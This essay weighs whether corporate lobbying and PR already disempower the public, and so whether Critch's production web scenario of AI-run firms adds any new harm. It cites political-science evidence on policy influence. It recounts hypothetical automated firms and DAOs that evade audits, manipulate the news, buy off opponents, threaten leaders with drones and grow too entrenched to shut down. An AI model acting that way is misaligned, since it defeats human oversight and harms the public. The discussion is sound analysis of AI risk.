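# Do Corporate PR and Lobbying Already Disempower the Public? An Objection to the Production Web Scenario

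## The production web and its use of media and lobbying

The production web is a hypothetical future in which companies that employ no people supply one another with everything they need, until humanity can no longer stop them. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) presents it as a way AI could lead to human extinction with no single machine, company or government primarily to blame. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, tells the story in four versions. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of society-wide harms from AI, retells it as an example of harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, includes it as one of two forecasting scenarios.

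In one of Critch's four versions of the scenario, the automated firms keep opposition down partly by choosing what people read about them. (An automated firm is a company in which AI systems do the work and management, with few or no human staff, whoever owns it.) Companies with human staff also try to influence what people read about them, and they pay lobbyists to talk to lawmakers and regulators. A reader may well object that Critch is describing what companies already do, with AI systems in place of human staff. The strength of this objection depends on what the firms in the story do, which differs a good deal between versions.

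### From office software to a closed economy

Version 1a begins with researchers publishing an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", office software that analyses a company's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. At this stage, companies adopt the software voluntarily because it works. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them and even resolve conflicts between colleagues, so they hand nearly all of their work over to it.

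Companies that keep human managers fall behind those that do not, so the management software spreads to nearly every industry, in some cases replacing managers up to the chief executive. Highly automated companies can negotiate and close deals very fast, and they gain most from trading with equally fast partners. Mostly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities therefore start to trade with each other and with "precision manufacturing" companies, whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. These companies form the production web, which can keep running with no input from companies outside it. One of them develops a version of the software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software itself. Within a few years, most of these companies have no human workers, and their former employees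 have retired with very generous packages.

Regulators lose track of what the firms are doing. Human-run banks are too slow for the firms, so they switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors who relied on records of ordinary payments now learn very little. Even the companies' worried board members cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. American antitrust law relies on the consumer welfare standard, which judges a company mainly by its effect on consumers. Because these companies sell people many goods at very low prices, a plaintiff would struggle to show any harm in court.

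Eventually everyone agrees that the firms' objectives do not include human survival. By then their facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can switch them off. The firms no longer have to keep people content to keep producing. Arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen dwindle, and humanity dies out.

Critch then changes the details. In version 1b, the software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In version 1c, the banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand regular reports on what the firms spend and how that spending benefits society. But some countries adopt looser rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either loosen their own rules or become less significant. When people finally ask their governments to shut the production web down, the governments find they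 could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

These three versions describe almost nothing that a lobbyist or press officer does. The public loses control because it cannot see what happens inside the firms, cheap goods leave it with little to complain about, and countries compete for business. In 1c, governments offer looser rules, and Critch mentions no company asking for them. The 2023 retelling has slightly more about public relations. Its management software recommends decisions that also bring managers "positive PR". The software has learned the firms' objectives by imitating human business leaders, and these objectives include social status as well as profit, size and market share. Reputation is thus one of the firms' goals, though Critch and Russell do not describe any campaign to improve it.

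### The version with news sites

The press enters the scenario in version 1d. Events move much faster, and the firms are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that broker deals and take a cut through software-enforced contracts. On day 1 a fictional company, CoinMart, releases bargaining software to encourage trade in its new digital currency. By day 60 dozens of DAOs exist. By day 90 many of them can model human institutions, including the stock market, very reliably and can infer private information from public traces. One DAO sets up a series of anonymous news sites to release its findings.

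These sites first target companies. Between days 90 and 100, they leak true information that subtly shifts the position of particular companies and makes them more willing to do business with DAOs. Readers of the sites do not know who publishes them. The method works, other DAOs copy it, and by day 150 DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company.

In the second half of the year, DAOs try to influence the wider public. One wealthy DAO buys control of major real estate companies and builds free solar-powered homes, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of month 12. Falling house prices give existing homeowners a reason to call for regulation, so many of them receive free cars, yachts and sometimes new houses to discourage them. Other DAOs subsidise the housing because it improves the public's view of DAOs in general. Meanwhile, almost everyone in the world sees news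 articles that DAOs have selected to show the new economy in a good light, though the articles could all be true. Some officials are worried, but governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the DAOs appear to be doing good, and for the time being they are.

The ordinary vocabulary of corporate influence fits these events only in part:

- **Lobbying** means attempts to influence legislators or regulators directly. No firm in any of the four versions lobbies by name. The nearest thing comes at the start of year two, when a DAO negotiates nuclear disarmament with heads of state, and there lethal drones visit some of the leaders to encourage them. That is a threat, and it belongs to a different subject.
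- **Public relations (PR)** is work that an organisation does or pays for to shape how the news and the public see it. The selected articles and the subsidised houses are PR on an enormous scale.
- **Astroturfing** means presenting a paid or fabricated campaign as spontaneous support from citizens. The anonymous sites come close, since they hide who is speaking, but they do not pretend to be a crowd.
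- **Regulatory capture** is the condition in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees ahead of the public. Critch's regulators are slow and short of information, and in 1c other countries undercut them, but the firms do not capture them.

The gifts to homeowners fit none of these terms very well. They buy off likely opponents one household at a time.

### Why Critch tells it four times

Critch tells several versions of the story, and he thinks they all share a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), which tends to the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front tend to choose the path, but who is at the front can change several times. Critch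 adds that it is sometimes easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by talking the whole group out of going than by persuading that person to leave the group.

In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch treats this pressure as a control loop, which pushes a system back on course whenever it strays. Wherever people still do the work slowly, a faster rival displaces them. The economy ends up in the same place whether managers or engineers are displaced first, and whether banks are automated or bypassed. Critch applies the same reasoning to the state. Human institutions must fall behind at some point for the firms to escape control, but it does not matter how or when.

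The news sites in version 1d are one such "how". Opacity plays the same role in 1a, and competition between countries plays much of that role in 1c. If a law against anonymous publishing removed the media campaign from 1d, the competitive pressure would remain, and Critch would expect it to operate in some other way. An objection to the media campaign alone therefore does not affect most of the scenario. But the idea of an agent-agnostic process also gives grounds for the objection. If it does not matter which agents carry out the steps, humans can carry them out too, and a company with a human board and press office may already be doing so.

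The process may be less robust than Critch suggests. One reviewer, who otherwise praised the post highly in a comment, was unconvinced by the assumption, present in nearly every version of the scenario, that a large part of the economy can and does make the most efficient change available. The reviewer noted that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can turn against a firm whose changes they dislike, but expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these objections. The point about customers still matters here because a firm that fears its customers' reaction has a reason to spend money on its image.

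### Manipulation and capture in Christiano's account

Influence over people is much more central to Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* than to Critch's post, which appeared two years later. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure. Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model of his behaviour and search for whatever will persuade him. If they instead want to help Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, trial and error will not work, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning can search through a huge number of strategies for hitting a measurable target, so Christiano expects it to improve persuasion much faster than it improves our ability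 to help people. He also expects it to amplify institutional habits that already favour whatever is easy to measure.

In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Christiano predicts that corporations will deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, which is easy to track, and that this will eventually mostly mean "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft." In Critch's version 1d, the media campaign supports a business that builds houses and grows food, whereas Christiano expects manipulation and capture to become the business itself once the search for profit is powerful enough. There may be no clear moment at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

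The second half of Christiano's post concerns patterns that expand their own influence. His examples include corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, both of which exist today. He uses "influence" to mean more than persuasion. In the discussion under the post, he agreed that the word had misled people and said he meant it to cover control of the military.

Hanson doubts that any of this would go as far as Christiano fears. Economists have studied extensively how much employers lose because they cannot see everything known and done by their agents, the people they pay to act on their behalf. Hanson knows of nothing in that literature to suggest that smarter agents serve their employers worse. The losses in its models are modest, even though the models typically assume perfectly rational agents. He suggests that a twelve-year-old king or queen is not obviously worse off for choosing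 abler ministers. This is a fair challenge when a company's owners hire an AI manager, but it is weaker when applied to the public, which did not hire the firm's management and cannot dismiss it. Hanson also lists hidden actions among the things that make agents harder to control, and Critch's auditors face this problem when the paper trail disappears.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) generalises stories of this kind. Its thesis is that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without a sudden takeover. Corporate influence contributes to this loss. Companies gain by replacing people with AI, and they use the resulting wealth to shape policy and public opinion in favour of more replacement, which makes them wealthier still. Kulveit and colleagues expect the usual corrections to weaken because institutions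 would depend less on human work.

A public is disempowered in this sense when it has lost the ability to change outcomes it cares about, through elections or any other means. A town that fails to keep out a supermarket has only lost a dispute, because it can still elect a different council next year.

Critch and Russell compare an unchecked AI industry to the fossil fuel industry, which people built but now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate, because oil companies interfere with regulation in many jurisdictions. They say the same was true of tobacco for many years, and that an unchecked AI industry could behave similarly, though potentially much faster. The comparison makes it easier to imagine an industry escaping the control of the society that created it, but it also grants that industries run by people have already partly done so. This leads to the objection that the production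 web scenario adds no new way for people to lose power. Corporations run by people already use lobbying and public relations to shape regulation, news and opinion, and the public already has great difficulty stopping them, so a production web that did the same would only continue a familiar condition.

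## The objection, premise by premise

The objection has three premises:

1. Corporations run by people already shape news, regulation and opinion so much that the public does not control them.
2. The production web would do the same things by the same means.
3. A new actor that does what existing actors already do does not disempower the public any further.

If all three premises are true, the production web would add nothing to the public's disempowerment through news, regulation and opinion. The conclusion covers only those channels, so someone could accept it and still worry that the automated firms in Critch's story would use up the world's drinking water.

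Premise 1 is a factual claim about what lobbying and public relations achieve, but its wording is ambiguous. "Does not control" could mean that the public has no control over corporations at all. Premise 3 would then be trivially true, because nobody can take away power that people do not have, but premise 1 would be very hard to believe. Critch and Russell cite oil and tobacco as industries that interfere with regulation, but they also describe regulation that works. Food regulators now prevent small amounts of lead, which nobody would notice in a single meal, from slowly damaging people's mental health. The objector can instead make the weaker claim that the public has much less control over corporations than it should. This is easier to believe, but it means the public still has some control to lose, so premise 3 needs its own argument.

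Premise 2 fits only part of the scenario. In versions 1a to 1c of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the firms do almost nothing to persuade anyone. Only the DAOs in version 1d run a media campaign and buy off likely opponents.

Even in version 1d, "the same means" is ambiguous. Press officers and DAOs both place favourable stories, but they face different limits, and the effect on the public depends on those limits. A press officer has to persuade an editor, works within a budget, and may one day tell a reporter what the company was hiding. The DAOs choose articles that reach almost everyone in the world, and they run some of the news sites themselves.

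### Reassurance and redirection

People draw two different lessons from the objection. Some find it reassuring, since humanity has long lived with large profit-seeking organizations and survived. Others use it to redirect attention to corporations, arguing that if corporations already do what people fear from AI, we should act on them now.

*The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* responds to a description of an AI system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to gain a decisive advantage, and then does what it wants. (The singularity is a hypothetical moment when AI overtakes human intelligence and transforms the world.) The essay replies, "We already have one of those", meaning profit-seeking firms. These firms have added a lot of value to the world, but they also harm people in many important cases and are very good at getting what they need. Readers who focus on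 the added value will probably feel reassured, while those who focus on the rest will want to do something about corporations.

The novelist Charlie Stross is one of the redirectors. In a 2017 keynote in Leipzig, he called corporations "slow AIs". According to Boing Boing (2017), he thinks technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting onto computers their fear of the businesses they nominally control.

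It is hard to hold both positions fully, because reassurance requires the present situation to be tolerable, while redirecting concern to corporations requires it not to be. Each position also needs an assumption beyond the three premises. The first assumes that whatever has kept corporations survivable would also work on automated firms. The second assumes that work on automated firms takes effort away from work on corporations, which is doubtful because many measures would apply to both. For example, Critch suggests reducing competitive pressure to a more tolerable level, which would also affect companies with human staff.

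The redirectors' evidence may even make the production web more worrying. Most of the firms in version 1a start out as ordinary companies that adopt office software. If ordinary companies already have great influence over their regulators, these firms would keep that influence after they automate.

### The case for AI risk, rewritten for corporations

The most careful argument on the reassuring side comes from Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, although she is not fully reassured herself. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, looks for gaps in the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. She summarises the usual argument in three steps:

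- AI systems more capable than the most capable human will probably pursue goals, partly because systems that do so are economically useful.
- Their goals will probably be disastrous for people. Nobody knows how to specify good goals or how to make a system adopt them, and a bad goal can be useful for a while. A system that maximises a company's revenue might earn the company a lot of money before it has the means to do so at society's expense.
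- Such systems could take control of the future from humans, either quickly or by gradually accumulating power and resources.

Grace then replaces AI systems with corporations and leaves the argument almost unchanged. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they have far more intelligence and resources than any single person. The same reasoning implies that they are about to end the world. People see real problems with corporations but do not generally expect them to kill everyone, so the original argument seems to prove too much.

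The obvious response is that corporations differ from advanced AI because they consist of humans, who can rein them in to some extent, and because they may be too stupid or incoherent to take over. Grace anticipates this and replies that if these features make corporations safe, the case for AI risk has to mention them and show that AI systems lack them.

She also says that if her counterargument held, the world would look much like the present one. Powerful systems would seek more power and have goals that do not match ours, but the goals would overlap with ours enough that many people would be glad the systems exist. She imagines AI systems that try to maximise Amazon's market share within broad legality. Everyone buys incredible amounts of stuff and wonders whether it is too much, but killing all humans never looks like the best strategy. She also imagines much better advertisements, soon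 followed by much better resistance to them. Overall, she considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

Grace does not discuss the production web. She attacks an argument about superhuman systems with bad goals, while Critch's story depends on competition among many firms. But his story partly meets her demand, because an automated firm is a corporation without one of the features on her list, the humans who might restrain it. How much those humans restrain a company today is open to dispute.

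Another problem with using corporations as the track record is that they are not the most powerful organisations people have built. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and governments have built nuclear arsenals and caused some of the worst disasters in history. A fair record of large human organisations would include governments and would be less comforting. Corporations also look fairly safe partly because governments restrain them. No large government would let a company keep nuclear weapons, for example. In version 1c of the production web, governments can no longer restrain the firms without a civil war.

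### Markets and bureaucracies as relatives of AI

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi also think that people already live among vast inhuman systems, but they include more than corporations. Farrell and Shalizi (2023) argue in *Behold the AI shoggoth* that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, belong to the same family as markets and bureaucracies, which are much older. The shoggoth is a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, a shapeless artificial servant that rebelled against its makers. Some people in the technology industry use it as a picture of what lies behind a friendly chatbot.

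*Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023), a longer version of the essay, argues that all of these systems condense more knowledge than any one person could hold. A car manufacturer does not need to know how anyone mines lithium or makes a battery, because the price of the battery summarises what matters. Bureaucracies do something similar with rules and categories, and democracies with votes and opinion polls. Life in a large society would be impossible without such systems, but people who lose their jobs to economic change or get stuck in an official procedure are at the mercy of something they cannot understand. Farrell adopts Shalizi's earlier view that the singularity happened one or two centuries ago, with the Industrial Revolution. On this view, machine learning will not rise up against us "any more (or any less) than markets, bureaucracy and democracy have already."

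Farrell and Shalizi returned to the subject in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A social technology is a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people. Large social technologies all rely on summaries that leave out most of the detail, and the choice of what to leave out helps some people and hurts others. Their example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. The market sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load. The owners of the grain elevators bought grain from farmers, then mixed just enough good grain into the worse grain for the whole lot to qualify for a higher grade. Farmers felt that the owners were stealing from them, but they struggled to organise against a system that looked purely technical and was hard to explain.

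Neither essay discusses the production web, but the grain elevators are a better precedent for version 1a than lobbying is. The farmers lost out because they could not easily show what was happening to them, and Critch's regulators have a similar problem auditing the automated firms. An objector who wants premise 2 to cover more than version 1d could start with the grain elevators.

Premise 3 is weaker. Farrell and Shalizi describe how markets and bureaucracies displaced older, more intimate forms of social organisation and changed who had power over whom. They expect AI, like these earlier social technologies, to relieve some problems, worsen others and create new ones. So AI can be the same kind of technology as markets and bureaucracies and still take power away from people who have it now.

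Farrell also points out that someone can, at least in principle, follow the paper trail of an ordinary bureaucratic decision and make a plausible guess at the reasons for it. This is much harder with a language model, because nobody can easily trace how its training data and internal calculations led to a particular answer. He sees this as an enormous challenge to current ideas of fair procedure.

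The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute contains a separate reason to doubt the scenario. Officials constantly have to trade off goals that have no common measure, such as the needs of an army and those of civilians in wartime. Optimisation cannot settle such conflicts, so Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI could replace bureaucracy wholesale. If the same is true of management, companies without human managers may work badly and a production web may never form. But a company can measure its profit, which gives it a simpler target than most government departments have. This doubt, if correct, makes the scenario unlikely, which is a different objection from saying that it would add nothing new.

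### How far corporations resemble advanced AI

The standard answer to the comparison between corporations and AI is that corporations are superintelligent, but only in a limited sense. AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI safety, gives this answer using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three types of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks as people do but much faster, a collective superintelligence combines many minds, and a quality superintelligence thinks better than any person can. Corporations come closest to the collective type, although Bostrom reserves that term for hypothetical systems far more powerful than any existing group of people.

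Combining many minds helps a great deal with some tasks and hardly at all with others. A large company can design a better airliner than any single engineer because its engineers can divide up the work. But Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against the rest of the world, whose players cooperated over the internet. Corporate strategy is probably more like chess than like aircraft design, so a company is often no shrewder than the few people who run it. Extra staff also cannot speed up work in which each step depends on the one before. Companies get a lot done but react slowly, which gives governments some time to respond.

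Corporations also do not pursue their aims single-mindedly. An executive may pass up a profitable plan for fear of prison, and colleagues often want different things. Tobacco companies have treated outsiders very badly, but they are still made up of people who would object to a plan that killed them too. Every company also has to deal with rivals, governments, trading partners and an opinionated public, whose members think about as fast and as well as its own staff.

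Corporations have been survivable for these reasons, which may not apply to a system that lacks the same features. Assuming that they do apply is an example of the continuum fallacy, which treats two things as alike because many small steps connect them. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Harmless supernova fallacy*, collects arguments of this kind. In one, someone reasons that a supernova must be manageable because society already has thermonuclear weapons and regulates them fairly well. Both release a lot of energy by nuclear fusion, but the methods that control the weapons would be useless against an exploding star.

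Using the objection to redirect concern from AI to corporations can go wrong in a similar way. The claim that corporations, not AI, are the real danger follows only if someone has first shown that AI is harmless or very unlikely to become powerful.

A list of differences does not defeat the objection either. Much of the standard answer concerns a single AI system far cleverer than any person, which the production web does not need. Some of the differences also have little to do with whether the public can stop a company. For example, being excellent at chess would not make an automated firm harder to regulate.

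### What would count as a difference in kind

Premise 3 is false as a general rule. A village that lives on one well may run dry if a company sinks a second into the same groundwater, even though the new well works exactly as the old one does. People can lose political power in the same way. Suppose they now win four in ten of their disputes with large companies. If new firms reduce that to one in ten using only ordinary lobbying and press work, people lose three quarters of the influence they had.

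So a difference in degree can matter as much as a difference in kind. The distinction is still useful because the two call for different responses. When companies gain more of the influence they already have, a government can strengthen its existing remedies, for example with stricter disclosure rules or a bigger budget for the regulator. But if a change in kind removes something those remedies depend on, strengthening them will not help.

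A difference in kind is a change that removes a check altogether. A check is anything that now limits corporate influence, such as cost, delay, rivalry between firms or the reluctance of staff. Three tests help to identify such a change:

- **Checks:** does the change remove something that limited the activity while it was going on?
- **Remedies:** does it put those responsible beyond the reach of existing remedies, such as courts, regulators, elections and boycotts?
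- **Reversal:** does it prevent people from undoing the result once they have seen it?

Remedies and the chance to reverse a result are also checks, but they work after the event. A clear yes to any one of these questions is enough to show a difference in kind.

Printing, for example, differs in kind from copying by hand, although in one sense both do the same thing by similar means. A scribe has to write out every copy of a pamphlet, so labour limits how many copies exist. A printer sets the type once and can then run off hundreds, which removes most of this limit, although paper and presses still cost money. A ruler who could once track down a dozen manuscripts has little hope of finding every printed copy, so confiscation no longer works. The ruler could license printers instead, since a press is bulky and hard to hide, but that is a new remedy that has to be devised. And once thousands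 of people have read the pamphlet, no ruler can make them forget it. Many readers welcomed printing, so a difference in kind need not be bad.

A supermarket chain that doubles its advertising budget still has to pay for every advertisement, and its rivals can respond with their own. Regulators can order it to withdraw a false claim, customers can shop elsewhere, and the chain can cut the budget next year. The answer to every test is therefore no, even though the extra advertising may put the last independent grocer in town out of business.

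The tests can also give different results for the same event. In the flash crash of 2010, trading algorithms from various companies wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Human traders had too little time to step in, so delay no longer worked as a check. But as Critch and Russell point out, people intervened afterwards and reversed the damage.

In Critch and Russell's own version of the production web, reversal is much harder. The world changes so gradually that people struggle to act together, and eventually the change becomes irreversible. Even in the best case, a shutdown leads to decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. The answer to the reversal test is clearly yes, but that does not settle the objection, because the main obstacle to a shutdown in that story is that people depend on the firms for their basic needs, and the objection concerns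 only news, regulation and opinion. To defeat the objection on its own terms, someone would have to show that automated firms would remove a check that still exists within those channels. That depends largely on how often companies run by people already get their way with lawmakers, regulators and the press.

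## How far law and regulation follow corporate lobbying

Companies can influence a law without controlling it. Suppose a legislature is considering a tax on sugary drinks, and lobbying by drinks companies cuts the tax's chance of passing from 60% to 40%. The companies have influenced the decision, but they control it only if the tax would fail no matter how many voters wanted it. The public may also be disempowered for a reason that has little to do with the companies, such as a deadlocked legislature that cannot pass the tax.

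Premise 1 of the objection is that corporate influence already shapes regulation so much that the public does not control corporations. To establish this, someone would have to show that public opinion makes little difference to policy and that corporate influence is the reason. Examples of successful lobbying, however many, would not be enough. The research most often cited in support of the premise concerns the US federal government.

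### The case that average citizens have no influence

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, the political scientists Gilens and Page (2014) tried to measure how much influence average citizens, well-off citizens and organised interest groups each have once the other two are taken into account. Gilens and his assistants collected 1,779 questions from national surveys conducted between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a specific change in federal policy. They searched news reports, government data and academic papers to find out whether each change happened within four years.

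For each question they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution, who stand for the average citizen, and among people at the 90th percentile, who stand for economic elites. For interest groups they used *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful groups in Washington, and added ten industries that reported very high spending on lobbying. They recorded which groups took a side on each proposal and turned the result into a score:

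ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

F is the number of groups in favour and O the number opposed, with a group that has only a mild preference counting as half. Because of the logarithms, each extra group on the same side changes the score less than the one before. A second supporter raises the score by about 0.41, and an eleventh raises it by about 0.09.

The preferences of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predict whether a policy changes when taken separately. When Gilens and Page put all three into one model, the coefficient for average citizens drops from 0.64 to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient for the affluent falls only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.76, as does the one for interest groups, from 0.59 to 0.56. With the other two held neutral, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether a small minority or a large majority of average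 citizens wanted it. Its chance rose from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five. The chance was 16% with five powerful groups strongly against it and none in favour, and 47% with groups strongly in favour.

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy, and several newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy. Those reports support the objection less than they seem to, because the affluent in this study are not corporations, which are represented only through the interest groups. Affluent here means a household income at the 90th percentile, about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. The views of people at that level have almost no correlation with the positions of business groups. They tend to want less government spending on practically everything, while defence contractors lobby for weapons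 programmes and hospitals for health care. If policy followed the affluent and ignored everyone else, democracy would be failing seriously, but that would not show that corporate lobbying was the cause.

### Agreement and influence

*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, examines how often people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile disagree about policy, and who wins when they do. According to a summary by the Institute for Free Speech, the two groups agree on roughly 90% of issues, and the rich get their way on 53% of the rest.

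Using Gilens and Page's own data, Bashir (2015) found that middle-income and affluent people were on opposite sides of 185 proposals, and that middle-income people got their way on 47% of them. Changes that at least 80% of the affluent wanted happened 52% of the time, compared with 47% for changes that at least 80% of middle-income people wanted. These counts contradict Gilens and Page's statement that citizens generally lose when they disagree with economic elites.

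But a win rate does not measure influence, since someone who calls heads on every coin toss wins about half the time without affecting the coin. Middle-income people were also more likely than the affluent to want things left as they were. Because the American system makes change difficult, they would have won many of these disputes even if no politician had listened to them.

Bashir also ran a simulation to show that Gilens and Page's method could find almost no influence for average citizens even when they had a lot. This part of the critique is less convincing because the simulation kept only about one in twenty of the data sets it generated, and those had unusually weak links between average citizens' views and policy.

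In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell University, looked at issues on which the middle class and the affluent differed in their support. Even there, policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. This can happen when 80% of one group and 65% of the other support a bill, because both groups still prefer it to most other bills.

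Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that this kind of agreement is not enough. He and Page had used “democracy by coincidence” to describe a system in which ordinary people get what they want only when they happen to agree with those who have the real influence. Gilens also calculated that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns's rejoinder, *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), pointed out that this figure came from 5.1% of the data. If the middle had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004 would have been different.

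Gilens is right that people can get what they want without having any control over the outcome. A passenger who wants to go where the driver is going has no control over the car, but discovers this only when they disagree. The public is in a similar position during the first year of version 1d of Critch's scenario, when the DAOs hand out houses and most people have little reason to object. How often disagreements occur therefore matters less than what happens when they do.

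### A pattern that can appear by accident

Enns has since argued that Gilens's data cannot show what happens when people disagree. In earlier work, Gilens had tried to separate the influence of income groups by looking only at proposals on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. There were 723 such proposals for people at the 10th and 90th income percentiles. Support among the affluent predicted whether a proposal passed (coefficient 0.46), but support among the poor did not (0.02).

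Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, attributes this result to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that exists within each of two groups disappears when someone combines them. Four invented bills show how it works:

| Bill | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which the affluent like more | 30% | 50% | 40% |
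| B, which the affluent like more | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C, which the poor like more | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| D, which the poor like more | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Between A and B, 20 more points of support among the poor goes with a 10-point higher chance of passing, and the same is true between C and D. But across all four bills, support among the poor seems to make no difference. The chance of passing is 40% for the bill with 30% support, an average of 40% for the two with 50% support, and 40% for the bill with 70% support. The trend disappears because the bills that the affluent like more have a better chance to begin with and also have less support among the poor.

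Enns found this arrangement in the real data. When he allowed for the two different starting points, the coefficient for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33 and that for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. He also simulated a world in which both groups had the same influence. When he applied Gilens's method to the simulated data, the estimated influence was zero for the poor and three times the true value for the affluent.

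Politicians who ignored the poor completely could have produced all four results in the table, so it doesn't show that politicians listen to the poor. Support among the affluent is enough to predict every bill's chance of passing: 30% support gives a 30% chance, 50% gives 40%, and 70% gives 50%. Enns accepts that his own correction has the same problem. When he simulated worlds in which only one group had any influence, the corrected method still gave both groups a coefficient of about 0.3. He concludes that the groups' preferences are too similar for these data to show whose views count.

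In a blog post called *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires …"?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns how much this changes politically. Bills that the affluent like more than the poor do still pass more often, which sounds close to what most people took from Gilens's work. Enns replied that this may not be an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. The proposal was among the bills with better chances because the affluent liked it more than the poor did, but most of the affluent did not support it either.

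Enns suggests that organised interests, the very rich or politicians themselves may have pushed such proposals forward. If so, billionaires or the largest corporations could be getting their way against nearly everyone, including the merely well-off. Gilens's data don't separately measure what the very rich want, but Gelman and Enns agree that the very rich probably have more influence than people at the 90th percentile.

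### What business groups get

For the objection, it matters more whether business groups leave any room for public opinion than how influence is divided between income groups. Their positions differ enough from the public's for Gilens's data to separate the two. When Enns put the public as a whole into one model with interest groups, both helped to predict whether policy changed. The coefficient was 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business groups, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. For mass-based groups, such as unions and the National Rifle Association, it was 1.11. (Enns used a different kind of model from Gilens and Page, so his coefficients are not comparable with theirs.)

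The public as a whole includes the affluent, and the views of the two groups correlate almost perfectly, so much of the public's apparent influence could still come from the affluent. But this result makes it hard to argue that business lobbying has stopped opinion outside the lobbies from influencing policy.

Gilens and Page also found that business groups have more total influence than mass-based groups, with coefficients of 0.43 and 0.24. The average business group has about as much influence as the average mass-based group, so the gap arises mainly because about twice as many business groups take part in a typical issue and they seldom oppose each other. Bashir points out that the numbers depend partly on the fact that Gilens and Page added business groups missing from the magazine's lists.

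The economist Mancur Olson had a well-known explanation for why ordinary people organise less than companies do. Suppose a tariff costs each of 100 million households three dollars a year and earns six companies $300 million between them. Few people would give up an evening to save three dollars, especially when most of the benefit would go to people who had done nothing. The companies, however, would gain enough to make hiring a team of lobbyists worthwhile.

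Money seems to have a limited effect on who wins a lobbying fight. *Lobbying and Policy Change*, by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, examined 98 cases of congressional policymaking in which interest groups were active, and compared the two sides' resources, including campaign contributions, lobbying spending and membership size. Gilens and Page report that in these cases the side with more resources had only a modest tendency to win. This may be because companies spend most when they expect a hard fight, so large budgets often accompany strong opposition.

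Success rates are also hard to interpret. The political scientist Mark Smith studied 2,364 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, took a public position. The Chamber seems to have got its way fairly often, but it may have avoided taking positions on issues it expected to lose. Even a campaign contribution does not always show that a company has power over a politician. Fred McChesney, a scholar of law and economics, argued that politicians sometimes threaten an industry with harmful legislation to extract contributions from it.

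The evidence that very large donations matter is stronger. After the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision allowed corporations and unions to spend unlimited amounts on independent election campaigning, the share of contributions from the top 1% of donors tripled. *Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United* (Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu, 2025) finds that legislators' votes became more responsive to the wealthy over the same period. The change was larger on fiscal bills and among legislators who got more of their funding from these donors. Because donors may give to politicians who already agree with them, the paper isolates the effect of contributions by using donors' deaths, which cut off money for unrelated reasons. These findings concern rich donors, however, and a company's lobbying budget may work differently.

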